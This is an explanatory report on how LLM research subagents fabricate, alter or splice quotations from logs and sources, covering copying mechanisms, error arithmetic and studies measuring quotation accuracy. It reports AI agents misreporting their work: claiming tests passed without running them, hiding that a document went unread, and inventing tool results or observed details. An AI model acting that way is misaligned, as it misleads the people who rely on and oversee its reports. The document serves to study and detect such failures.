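# Fabricated quotations from LLM research subagents and how to verify them against raw logs

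## Subagents, raw logs and what a quotation claims

A fabricated quotation is a passage presented as someone's exact words when those words do not appear in the source. The problem has taken a new form now that researchers use language models to read long records, such as interviews, news articles and the logs of AI systems. The model returns a summary with a few quotations meant to show what the records contain. The summary may describe a real pattern even if some of the quotations contain words that nobody wrote. Researchers can verify the quotations only by checking the unedited record, but they usually use a model because that record is too long to read.

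### From a question to a report

A language model is a program that continues a given text one short unit (a token) at a time. By itself, it can only produce text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line, in a loop. The model writes a request, a surrounding program carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model reads that result before writing its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on length or cost.

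A subagent is a language model that does one part of a task for another model or program and returns a report. The orchestrator is the model or program that assigns the work and combines the reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) calls the orchestrator the "lead agent". OpenAI's *Subagents*, which documents the coding tool Codex, defines a subagent as a delegated agent that Codex starts for a specific task. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted in March that coding agents now widely support subagents.

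Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, as in one of Anthropic's tests. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it, because the system cuts off its working text after 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and the limits of its task. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, searches again and summarizes its findings for the lead agent. The lead agent combines these reports and either starts more subagents or stops. A separate citation agent then uses the documents and the draft to locate each claim in the sources, and the user receives the report. In Anthropic's test, this system found the board members where a single agent failed, though such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

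*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use: instructions, responses, written reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs, and details such as times and error codes. A raw log is that record as first saved, before any model has summarised it. When the research is about agents, there are two sets of raw logs, the records under study and the subagent's own transcript, which shows what it searched and opened while preparing its report. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Subagents in the SDK*, only the subagent's final message goes back to the main agent, which may summarise it. The subagent's transcript stays in a separate file, which Anthropic's coding tool deletes after 30 days by default.

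### Why the reading is delegated

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a study of 6,390 transcripts, each the log of one attempt at a cybersecurity puzzle. Nine models each attempted 71 puzzles ten times. Most transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages, and many contained more than 10,000 words. (*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the Institute's shorter web version, describes many of them as the length of a novel, which would be much longer, but the full write-up is the better authority.) Reading a thousand transcripts of 10,000 words each would take one person about 670 hours at 250 words a minute, or about seventeen working weeks.

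In roughly 30% of the attempts by one model, which the study labels B4, the transcript ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of the model's own messages in those transcripts were variants of a one-sentence refusal. The transcripts needed to be read because a table of pass rates would have recorded those attempts as failures without showing that B4 had never tried.

The Institute's staff read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks by hand and used programs to analyse the length and make-up of the whole set of transcripts. On a subset they also ran scanners, which are automated checks that look for a given behaviour in logs. Some scanners searched for set phrases, and others asked a language model whether each message contained a certain statement or its equivalent. Checking 90 transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would have cost around £2,100, but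 the actual figure would probably have been lower because the 90 were long failed attempts.

Phrase searches require even fewer resources, but they miss too much. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few but missed others that were worded differently. A language model can recognise a refusal however it is worded. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from CAISI, the Institute's American counterpart, says that AI-assisted review in general becomes more appealing as agents take on longer tasks.

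Having a subagent read the logs also saves space in the orchestrator's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. A few long logs may fill that window. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends delegating log files for this reason, because most of the log text stays in the subagent's context and the orchestrator receives a summary.

The Institute's language-model scanners could return only one of two labels for each message, statement present or statement not present. They therefore could not invent a quotation, but they also gave the reader no evidence to judge. A subagent that has to report findings writes prose and supplies quotations as evidence, which it can invent.

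### What quotation marks assert

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that quotation marks generally indicate that a passage reproduces the speaker's words verbatim. They lend the author credibility and let readers reach their own conclusions instead of relying on the author's description. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued the journalist Janet Malcolm for libel over passages she had printed as his words. None of the disputed passages appeared in identical form in more than 40 hours of taped interviews.

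A writer who quotes a source in a research report claims that the source exists, that the named speaker said or wrote the passage, and that the wording is exact. Each claim can be false while the others are true. For instance, the log may exist and contain the sentence, but in a message from the user rather than the agent.

An accurate quotation may still not support the claim it accompanies. Suppose a report states that an agent skipped its tests, and quotes the agent's message "All tests pass". The log exists and contains that exact message from the agent, but if the agent had run the tests a minute earlier, the quotation does not support the claim. In discussing journalism, the US Supreme Court likewise observed that an exact quotation taken out of context can distort what the speaker meant.

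The Court declined to treat every alteration as a falsehood, because interviewers reconstruct speech from notes and tidy its grammar. For the purposes of libel, an altered quotation counts as false only if the change materially affects its meaning. Subagents don't deserve the same latitude, even when they get the gist right, because most agent logs are already written text and don't need to be reconstructed or tidied. Much of the evidence is also in small words, so misquoting "the tests should pass" as "the tests pass" hides the doubt the agent expressed. A subagent can still report the gist without quotation marks.

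### How a quotation can fail

In a log invented for this example, a coding agent writes to its user: "I've rewritten the parser. I haven't run the test suite yet, but the change is small and the tests should pass." A report could misquote this message in any of the following ways.

| Failure | What the report prints | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | "I haven't run the test suite yet, but the change is small and the tests will pass." | "Should" has become "will" |
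| Spliced | "I've rewritten the parser … the tests should pass." | Every word is in the log, but the cut removes the admission that no tests had run |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | "I left the tests for later, since the edit was minor." | The gist is close and the wording is new |
| Wrong speaker | The agent's exact sentences, credited to the user | The words are right and the attribution is false |
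| Wholly invented | "All 48 tests are green and coverage has gone up." | No passage in the log corresponds to it |

The altered, paraphrased and invented versions are all fabricated quotations by the definition at the start of this section, because each presents words as verbatim that the log does not contain. The distinction still matters to anyone deciding how much of a report to keep, because they can replace an altered quotation with the real passage it came from, but an invented one has no such passage.

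Human writers produced most of these failures long before language models did. Malcolm's article quoted Masson as planning to make Anna Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun". He said something similar about the house on tape, but at that point he was talking about the value of Freud's library. In another passage, Masson explains that he changed his middle name because "it sounded better", but the closest remark on tape is that he "just liked it". In a third taped passage, a director of the Freud archives urges Masson to keep silent about his dismissal, first because silence is honourable and then because the archives might one day take him back. Masson comments that the man had picked the wrong person. The printed version cut the hint of a return without marking the omission with an ellipsis, so Masson seems to be answering the appeal to honour. The Los Angeles Times (1993), covering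 the trial, reported that Malcolm also joined statements from several interviews into one, which she called "compression".

The phrase "intellectual gigolo", which the article had Masson apply to himself, has no counterpart on the tapes. That does not quite prove it was invented, because Malcolm maintained that some conversations had taken place off tape and that she had typed up notes of them, which Masson denied. The Court found that five of the six passages differed enough in meaning from the tapes to go to a jury. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but not written with the recklessness that libel requires. Likewise, a quotation's absence from a subagent's log proves fabrication only if the log is complete. Before calling a quotation invented, a checker has to know whether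 the saved log includes everything the subagent could read, including the model's written reasoning and the outputs of its tools.

Quotations from agent logs are easy to attribute to the wrong speaker because the logs' speaker labels can be misleading. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, whenever a model stopped without calling a tool, the surrounding program inserted a message urging it to continue, which appeared in the log under "User". A report that quoted this message as a human instruction would match the log's wording and label but name the wrong speaker.

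Language models have carried both misattribution and invention into print. The OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, concerns Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*. The book contained several fabricated and misattributed quotations that ChatGPT and Claude had generated. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and is working with editors on corrections. (The entry's description is itself marked as AI-generated.)

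### A constructed example: 200 coding-agent logs

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An orchestrator gives a subagent 200 logs of coding agents at work and asks how often an agent told its user that tests had passed without having run them. The subagent reports that this happened in 61 logs. As an example, it quotes the agent in log 137: "I ran the full test suite and all tests pass, so the change is safe to merge."

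The true number is 60. The sentence is not in log 137, nor in any of the other 199.

The behaviour in the example also occurs in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes assistants that could not verify a piece of work, in some cases because no test had run, but still reported it as working, passing or confirmed.

The subagent's count is off by half a percentage point, 30.5% against 30%, which is too little to change anyone's conclusion. A model can come that close without reproducing the wording of a single log. Readers tend to judge a report as a whole, so if they recount the logs and get 60, they may trust the quotation without checking it and publish it. They may also reject a finding that is almost exactly right because they can't find the quotation in log 137.

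Even a genuine sentence of this kind would show only that an agent claimed a test had been run. Showing that the test was never run would require the record of the agent's tool calls.

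## Why a subagent can get the pattern right and the words wrong

In the constructed example, counting the logs was easier for the subagent than quoting log 137. The count needed only a yes-or-no answer for each log, and a wrong "yes" in one could cancel a wrong "no" in another. The quotation needed every word in order, so any wrong word made it inaccurate. A model can therefore count well and quote badly even with the full text in its context window. If part of the text is missing, the model may not have the passage it needs to copy.

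### Generating a quotation

A language model has no copy command of its own, so it generates a quotation the same way it generates the prose around it. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks either the highest-scoring token or one at random, weighted by score. Inside a quotation, the next word of the source usually scores highest because the source is in the context window, but another word can outscore it.

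In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the score a model gives the correct source token with the highest score it gives any other token. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token copies correctly only when the margin between them, the correct token's score minus the other, is positive. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens had a large positive margin, while the errors clustered around zero.

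Some of these errors were substitutions in the middle of a passage. One model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" and got every surrounding character right. Other errors came at the end of a passage, where a model continued past the last word or stopped too soon. One model was asked for a whole laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence, because the margin turned negative at the first word of the second. The models always took the top-scoring token, so none of these errors came from random sampling. A subagent that writes "the tests will pass" instead of "the tests should pass" may have made the same kind of substitution, because both words fit the sentence.

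### How models copy from context

Language models copy mainly with attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type called an induction head. If a log contains "parser crashed" and the model has just written "parser", the head attends to "crashed", the token that followed "parser" earlier, and raises its score as the next token. Repeating this step reproduces a passage. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on models' internal workings, the mechanism is more complex in larger models but still relies on matching repeated sequences.

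Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head that copies meanings. Token induction heads attend to the next token of the source, while concept induction heads attend to the end of the next whole word and copy its meaning. They disabled each type in turn by replacing its output with an average. Llama-2-7b got worse at translating words and finding synonyms without its main concept heads, but it could still copy. Disabling its main token heads stopped it from copying nonsense, though it could still translate.

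They then disabled 32 token heads and prompted the model to copy a sentence verbatim. It paraphrased instead, dropping the phrase "not without pleasure" and changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop more compactly.

This is the best-tested explanation of how a quotation can keep a source's meaning but not its wording. The evidence shows that a model can carry meaning and wording separately, but not that an intact model misquotes for this reason. The four models tested had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the results for one of them, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear. The idea that the concept heads sometimes outweigh the token heads in a large, intact model is conjecture.

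Intact models paraphrase inside quotation marks, whatever the cause. *Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research* describes an analysis of six interviews in which Copilot kept the essential meaning but rephrased passages that the method required it to copy word for word. *The Model-Generation Audit*, a blogger's check of 33 AI-written posts, found invented quotations in about ten of them, though these usually got the source's position roughly right. When another model corrected a misreported remark by the investor Warren Buffett, it added a clause that Buffett had not written.

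Ordinary models also spread copying over many attention heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models with a separate component for copying. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, and had 4 induction heads in the rest of the network instead of 13 to 15.

### How often copying fails

Zhang and colleagues tested exact copying on four kinds of text. The table gives the share of passages that each model reproduced exactly, ignoring blank lines and similar differences in layout. The last column shows results for Qwen3-8B after further training on examples of each task.

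| Text to copy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 56.0% | 41.8% | 16.3% | 96.5% |
| Passages from scientific articles | 77.2% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 94.5% |
| Code | 97.4% | 90.8% | 80.4% | 97.8% |
| Random keys | 99.2% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 90.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied almost every meaningless key, so it can evidently copy long strings. But it failed on nearly a quarter of the scientific passages, even though the instruction named the section and gave the opening words. Meaningful prose may be harder to copy because its words have plausible alternatives and it has several natural places to stop. The contract scores exaggerate the wording problem, since the model also had to pick out the right clauses and put them into a structured format.

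Further training on a few hundred to about two thousand examples raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 60% to 95%. This suggests that much of the failure comes from tendencies that ordinary training doesn't correct. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) proposes two causes. Training minimises the average error per token and gives no special weight to getting a long output entirely right, and later training for helpfulness may favour summaries over long, repetitive text. Both explanations fit the result, but neither has been tested directly.

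Training doesn't eliminate every kind of copying error. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copy strings of two symbols and convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs that fitted easily into their context windows, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. Qwen3-8B still failed after training on the two-symbol task.

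Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block, then changed some symbols at random. The more intact repetitions a string kept, the less often the models copied it correctly. The researchers conjecture that models rely partly on position and partly on matching the last few symbols, and that matching fails when the same few symbols occur in many places. They found signs of both methods in small models they trained themselves, but did not look inside the three large ones.

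Agent logs are repetitive, like the strings of zeros and ones in the tests. They repeat the same commands, error messages and status lines many times, or the same refusal, as in the UK AI Security Institute's study. If a subagent copies by matching recent words, it could start quoting one message and continue with another that opens the same way, splicing the two without an ellipsis. This is an inference, since the tests used symbols and numbers rather than prose.

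Copying errors also become more likely as the amount of text grows. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) studied a travel agent that filtered tables of flights and retyped the results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answer was fully correct in 83% of runs when the original table had 5 rows and in 6% when it had 100. When the model only chose the filter and a program delivered the rows, all 93 runs were correct. Accuracy collapsed at a larger table size for a stronger model, at roughly 198 rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with fewer than 10 for GPT-4o-mini.

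In a larger set of conversations, the retyped tables were fully correct in only 46% of turns but averaged 83% when Hoang gave partial credit for each correct entry. A table with errors could still be mostly right. The errors persisted because each retyped table became part of the model's input for the next turn.

### The arithmetic of a long quotation

Small error rates add up over a long quotation. If a model copies each token correctly with probability *a*, and errors are independent, it copies *n* tokens exactly with probability *a*ⁿ. For example, if accuracy is 99.5% per token, a 40-token quotation (about 30 English words) has about an 82% chance of being exact, and a 100-token quotation has about a 61% chance.

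Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) argues that errors in successive tokens are correlated because the model processes every token with the same fixed components. If errors cluster, more quotations contain none at the same average error rate. For example, if errors always came in groups of five, about 90% of 100-token quotations would be exact.

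*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, rather than being equally likely at every token, and that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. Suppose a 100-token quotation has five key tokens, each with a 10% chance of error, and the rest are always copied correctly. The chance of an exact copy is 0.9⁵, or 59%, close to the earlier figure. If a quotation twice as long has only one more key token, its chance is 53%, whereas the simple formula gives 37%.

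### When there is nothing to copy

In the copying experiments, the models had the source text in their context windows. A subagent may have lost it or never had it.

**The subagent never opened the source.** *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that had to make a decision based on a document. It tried several tools, but they all failed. Its final answer was "Terminate Program", and it didn't mention that it hadn't read the document. *AgentAM* (2026) tested a similar failure by running an assistant for metal 3D printing 725 times without its tools. The model never said that it lacked access. It wrote a fake tool call as text in 80.4% of runs, and in 17.5% it also wrote the tool's result, with invented figures.

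A subagent that invents the contents of a log in this way could then quote the invented text accurately. The quotation would match the subagent's own transcript but not the raw log.

Incomplete reading does not always lead to a false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a review of 240 mathematical proofs in which Claude Opus 5 opened 87 files and read 35% of the lines. The model reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named the main group it had left unread.

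A subagent can invent details when its source is cut short. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) gave a model a screen with fragments of error messages, including one that broke off at "Gateway Ti...". The model made up a 30-second timeout and a retry mechanism and presented both as things it had observed. It did so even when it always took the top-scoring token, so the invention was its most likely continuation. The experiment deliberately blocked the agent's other ways out of the conversation, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is common.

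The model may fill in missing details from what it learned in training. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) suggest this in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, where they checked 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed to videos. Most of the unsupported claims added specifics or overstated the source, and few contradicted it outright. Claims that departed from the video's vocabulary were more often unsupported. These are correlations, and they did not test where the extra details came from.

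**The subagent used mostly the beginning.** A model can also neglect most of a document even when it has the full text. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) found that Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of datasets that sometimes exceeded 150 pages.

**Only a summary remained.** An agent that works for hours can fill its context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the agent replaces its context with a summary or a selection. Anything left out no longer reaches the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line tool all use summaries, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).

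*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) explains that compaction keeps the gist and loses exact values, exceptions and fine distinctions first. A subagent might therefore retain the fact that the agent in log 137 claimed a full test run, but not the agent's exact words. It can reopen the log to recover them, but if it writes the quotation from the summary instead, it has to make up the wording. This explanation follows from how compaction works, but the evidence is about lost facts and task performance, not quotations.

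**The prompt demanded a quotation.** *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this explanation by giving models support tickets for untranscribed phone calls and a form that required the customer's mood and a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 invented the mood in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, writing instead that none was available. According to the paper's abstract, the model quoted customers it never heard, but the field-by-field count contains no such case. The three Claude models refused to fill in the form as it stood.

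Usman's explanation is that a free-text field has room for a disclaimer, while a fixed list of moods does not. This explanation is incomplete, because five smaller open models invented text even when they could leave the field blank. Given a social media post with no visible replies, they filled in a "representative reaction" in all 203 usable trials. The test therefore shows that demanding a quotation causes some models to invent one, though the strongest models tested resisted the demand. The forms also made it obvious that evidence was missing. The experiment did not cover less clear cases, such as a subagent that has read 200 logs and needs one more example.

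### Kim's spliced quotations

Tae Kim's *How I Caught My LLM Fabricating Its Own Evidence* describes several of these problems in one system. Kim was building a database of causal relations from trade and tariff news, and a language model had to copy out the sentence in the article that justified each relation. Many of the sentences it returned were not in the articles.

In the clearest pattern, the splice, the model joined two sentences from different parts of an article with an ellipsis and presented them as one continuous quotation. The ellipsis looked like an ordinary editorial cut, but the sentences were unrelated. Kim believes the model had already selected the relation and then assembled evidence to fit it.

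Kim had also been cutting each article to a few thousand characters to save space in the context window. When the supporting sentence came after the cut, the model wrote a plausible version of it. Kim then changed the program to process the full article or nothing. After searching the articles for every quotation already in the database, Kim withdrew 122 documents with stitched quotations. The clean-up covered more than 500 documents in total.

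The mismatches are well established because a program compared the text character by character. Some may have been trivial, since even a difference in punctuation counted as a mismatch. Kim doesn't give the total number of quotations, so we can't calculate an error rate from the account.

The causes are less certain. Kim doesn't report testing the same articles with and without truncation, and truncation can't explain a splice whose two halves were both in the text. An ellipsis may make the model less likely to copy the source accurately, because in ordinary writing almost any later sentence can follow an ellipsis, and the model has no preceding words to match when it resumes. That would fit what Wen and colleagues found about copying, but it is conjecture.

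### Why the count can still be right

Of the 200 logs, 60 contain a false claim that tests had passed. If the subagent judges each log separately with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it flags 90% of the logs with a false claim and clears 95% of the logs without one. It would correctly flag 54 of the 60 logs and wrongly flag 7 of the other 140, so it would report 61.

The subagent has misjudged 13 logs, missing 6 and wrongly flagging 7, so its total is off by only one. But the 7 wrongly flagged logs, out of 61 flagged in total, contain no sentence to quote as an example of the behaviour. If the prompt requires a quotation for every flagged log, the subagent has to leave those seven blank or quote something irrelevant or invented. Even if it gives only five examples, chosen at random from different flagged logs, there is a 47% chance that at least one comes from the seven.

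An accurate figure is therefore weak evidence that the text beside it is accurate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session in which Claude Fable 5 produced correct tables from a set of result files but also made three unsupported claims about the study behind them, including an invented account of what a script did. The model used the same confident tone throughout.

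### When the count is wrong too

The subagent's errors nearly cancelled because the behaviour was fairly common. At these error rates, they cancel exactly when about a third of the logs contain a false claim. If only 6 of the 200 logs contained one, the same subagent would find about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. It would report 15, two and a half times the true number, and most of its examples would be wrong. A researcher who knows the two error rates can correct the total, but can't tell from them which logs the subagent misjudged.

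The calculation also assumes that the subagent judges every log separately and adds up the results correctly. Models are much less reliable when they have to count across one long input. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa et al., 2025) gave models large collections of short texts and asked questions such as how many belonged to each category. Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The individual texts were easy to classify, but the models failed at finding the relevant ones and adding them up.

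Extra reasoning helped little on long inputs. A higher reasoning setting improved GPT-5-nano's results only up to about 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to label every item in turn and ran out of room, and Bertsch and colleagues found no answer in 56% of the attempts they sampled. Newer models may do better. When the records are separate, as logs are, a program can avoid the problem by sending them to the model one at a time and counting the labels itself.

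That doesn't help if the model overlooks most of a long record. Copilot's themes came largely from the same opening pages as its quotations, so a pattern that appeared only later in the interviews could have been missing from both.

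## How often model quotations match their sources

Studies of model quotations have found failure rates from zero to well over half. Much of the difference comes from how each study defined a match and what it gave the model to read. The best results come from large recent models quoting short passages from a few pages of supplied text.

### Quoting from supplied text

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models from six companies on 222 synthetic clinical questions. (This is a separate study from *When Copying Is Hard*, whose first author is also called Zhang.) A language model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections of four medical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes: one asking for a fact, one about a specific patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. A second model picked the relevant guideline sections for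 each question, usually about four, and all fourteen models received the same sections.

The prompt asked for an answer of two or three sentences. After each claim, the model had to name the section it relied on and copy a short passage from it. Zhang and colleagues then put the answers through a series of checks:

1. A language model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether each claim had a citation attached.
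3. The program looked for the quoted words in the cited section. It ignored differences in case, spacing and similar formatting, and it accepted an ellipsis if the pieces around it appeared in the section in the same order.
4. An LLM judge, a language model that grades text by a written rule, decided whether the matching quotations supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

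The table shows ten of the fourteen models. The two middle columns give shares of the quotations each model produced, and the last two give shares of its claims.

| Model | Quotations | Exact match | Passed the wording check | Claims with a passing quotation | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
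| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 717 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 673 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 676 | 88.5% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 60.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 78.8% | 55.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8% | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

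At least 94.5% of the quotations from each of eleven of the fourteen models passed the wording check, including all 1,065 from Claude Opus 5. The other three models were small and cheap. One of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, and 31% of its quotations, or about 240, failed.

A quotation could fail the check because the model had changed a word, paraphrased, invented the passage, or copied a real sentence and cited the wrong section. Zhang and colleagues did not count these cases separately, so the 31% is not a fabrication rate. The check also accepted spliced quotations that had an ellipsis, which made up 7.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations but almost none of the larger models'.

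The large models did better in the clinical test than *When Copying Is Hard* would suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced only 77.2% of scientific passages exactly in that paper's copying tests, but in the clinical test 93.0% of its quotations were exact and 99.2% passed. One likely reason is that the copying test specified the passage, so a model failed if it stopped before the end. In the clinical test the model chose its own passage, so a quotation that stopped early was still verbatim. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's quotations were also short, averaging about 180 characters, or roughly 30 words.

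### Exact words that prove too little

Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Nearly all the other quoted claims had partial support. In one answer, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation". The guideline passage it quoted recommended discussing aspirin and gave the dose, but not when to start.

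Additions of this kind accounted for 347 of the 401 quoted claims that fell short. Another 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must".

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence. It found a passage for 316 of the 345 claims it tried, which raised the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of Claude Opus 5's claims therefore had a basis in the text, but Opus had quoted too little of it. The 85.1% may be slightly too high because, although a program confirmed the wording of each recovered passage, the model that found the passage also decided that it was sufficient.

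The original prompt contributed to the problem by asking for a "short" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's fully supported share rose to 54.0%, and 97.2% of its claims still had a verbatim quotation. The same change lowered GPT-4.1 mini's share of claims with a verbatim quotation from 36.3% to 21.1%.

Claude Opus 5 also wrote long sentences, which are harder to support in full. More than half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words. Length doesn't explain the whole gap with GPT-5.4, though, because even among claims under 25 words, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

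Over three runs of the whole experiment, between 98.0% and 99.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a verbatim quotation. The share of claims that were fully supported varied more, from 37.1% to 43.4%. The published headline figure is 37.1%, from the lowest run. Support ratings also depended on the judge. Of the claims with a verbatim quotation, the main judge rated 37.8% fully supported, a second judge 38.9% and a third 29.6%.

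Zhang and colleagues call their setup close to a best case, because they wrote every question from a passage known to answer it.

### How the matching rule changes the rate

The same set of quotations can produce very different failure rates. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 67 veterinary questions, with up to ten research articles per question. The models had to support each claim with excerpts and give each excerpt's line numbers. They produced 12,653 excerpts, averaging 128 characters.

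A program first looked for each excerpt on the cited lines. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the excerpts that didn't match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. The table shows how the share of accepted excerpts rises as the criteria loosen.

| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Also allowing ellipses and formatting differences | Also allowing faithful paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
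| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 91.0% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 85.5% |

Mistral Small 4's failure rate is 58.5% under the strictest rule and 14.5% under the loosest. The middle column is closest to this report's definition of a fabricated quotation, which includes paraphrases in quotation marks. By that definition, about 38% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts and 2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were fabricated. These figures are estimates, because the sorting was right for 89 of the 100 excerpts that Kartáč and colleagues checked by hand.

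Some quotations fail the strictest rule because of where they appear in the cited article, not because of their wording. DeepSeek V3.2's exact-match rate rises from 71.4% to 77.0% when a match anywhere in the article counts. GPT-5.4 scores low mostly because it often uses ellipses. In the clinical test, its exact-match rate was higher, at 94.3%, and none of its quotations passed only because ellipses were allowed. The two studies used different prompts and source texts, so a model's quoting habits evidently depend on the task.

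### Quoting from interviews

The highest failure rate comes from a study of an older product on a harder task. In September 2024, Jowsey and colleagues used Microsoft Copilot to analyse five public datasets on health topics, mostly interviews. Human researchers had published analyses of the same material before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they were unlikely to have used generative AI.

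The researchers used a single prompt to ask Copilot to find four to eight themes in an uploaded dataset, support each with participant quotations, document the process and keep the report under 800 words. Copilot took one to two minutes. The researchers ran the prompt three times per dataset but assessed only the first report, which two people checked.

They searched the data for each whole quotation, then for runs of three words from it and for key words. They classed a quotation as "correct" if it was verbatim, "modified" if some words differed but the message was the same, and "fabricated" if they could find no similar sentence, or even part of one, in the data.

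| | Copilot, average across datasets | Copilot, total | Human researchers, average across datasets | Human researchers, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.0% | 22 | 79.1% | 101 |
| Modified | 6.5% | 3 | 6.2% | 11 |
| Fabricated | 57.5% | 33 | 14.8% | 15 |
| All quotations | | 58 | | 127 |

(The totals follow from the published averages per dataset.)

The average fabrication rate across the five datasets is 57.5%, which the abstract rounds to 58%, with a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points. The rates calculated from the published figures are 0%, 20%, 80%, 87.5% and 100%, so the average describes none of the datasets well. In the report with no fabrications, all 14 quotations were accurate.

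One of the fabricated quotations reads, "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue, especially for Scotland". It sounds more like a line from a summary than someone speaking in an interview. Jowsey and colleagues suggest it may combine several statements, but they could not identify which ones.

The true human rate is probably well below 14.8%, because one of the five research teams had published only 15 of its 54 interview transcripts. Jowsey and colleagues counted that team's quotations as fabricated when they may have come from the other 39. But they also failed to find some quotations from a second team, which had published its full dataset. Neither team answered their emails.

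The figures to cite are in the paper's table of averages, not in the paragraph below it. That paragraph gives fabrication rates of 44.5% for Copilot's quotations and 20.5% for the human researchers', but those numbers are the standard deviations.

In November 2025, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues published *Correction*, which replaced two supplementary tables and a supplementary figure, including the list of quotations and the chart of their accuracy. They described the originals as incorrect but did not explain the errors. They did not change the main article, so the 58% and 79% figures and the paragraph with the standard deviations remain as published.

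### The dispute over Copilot

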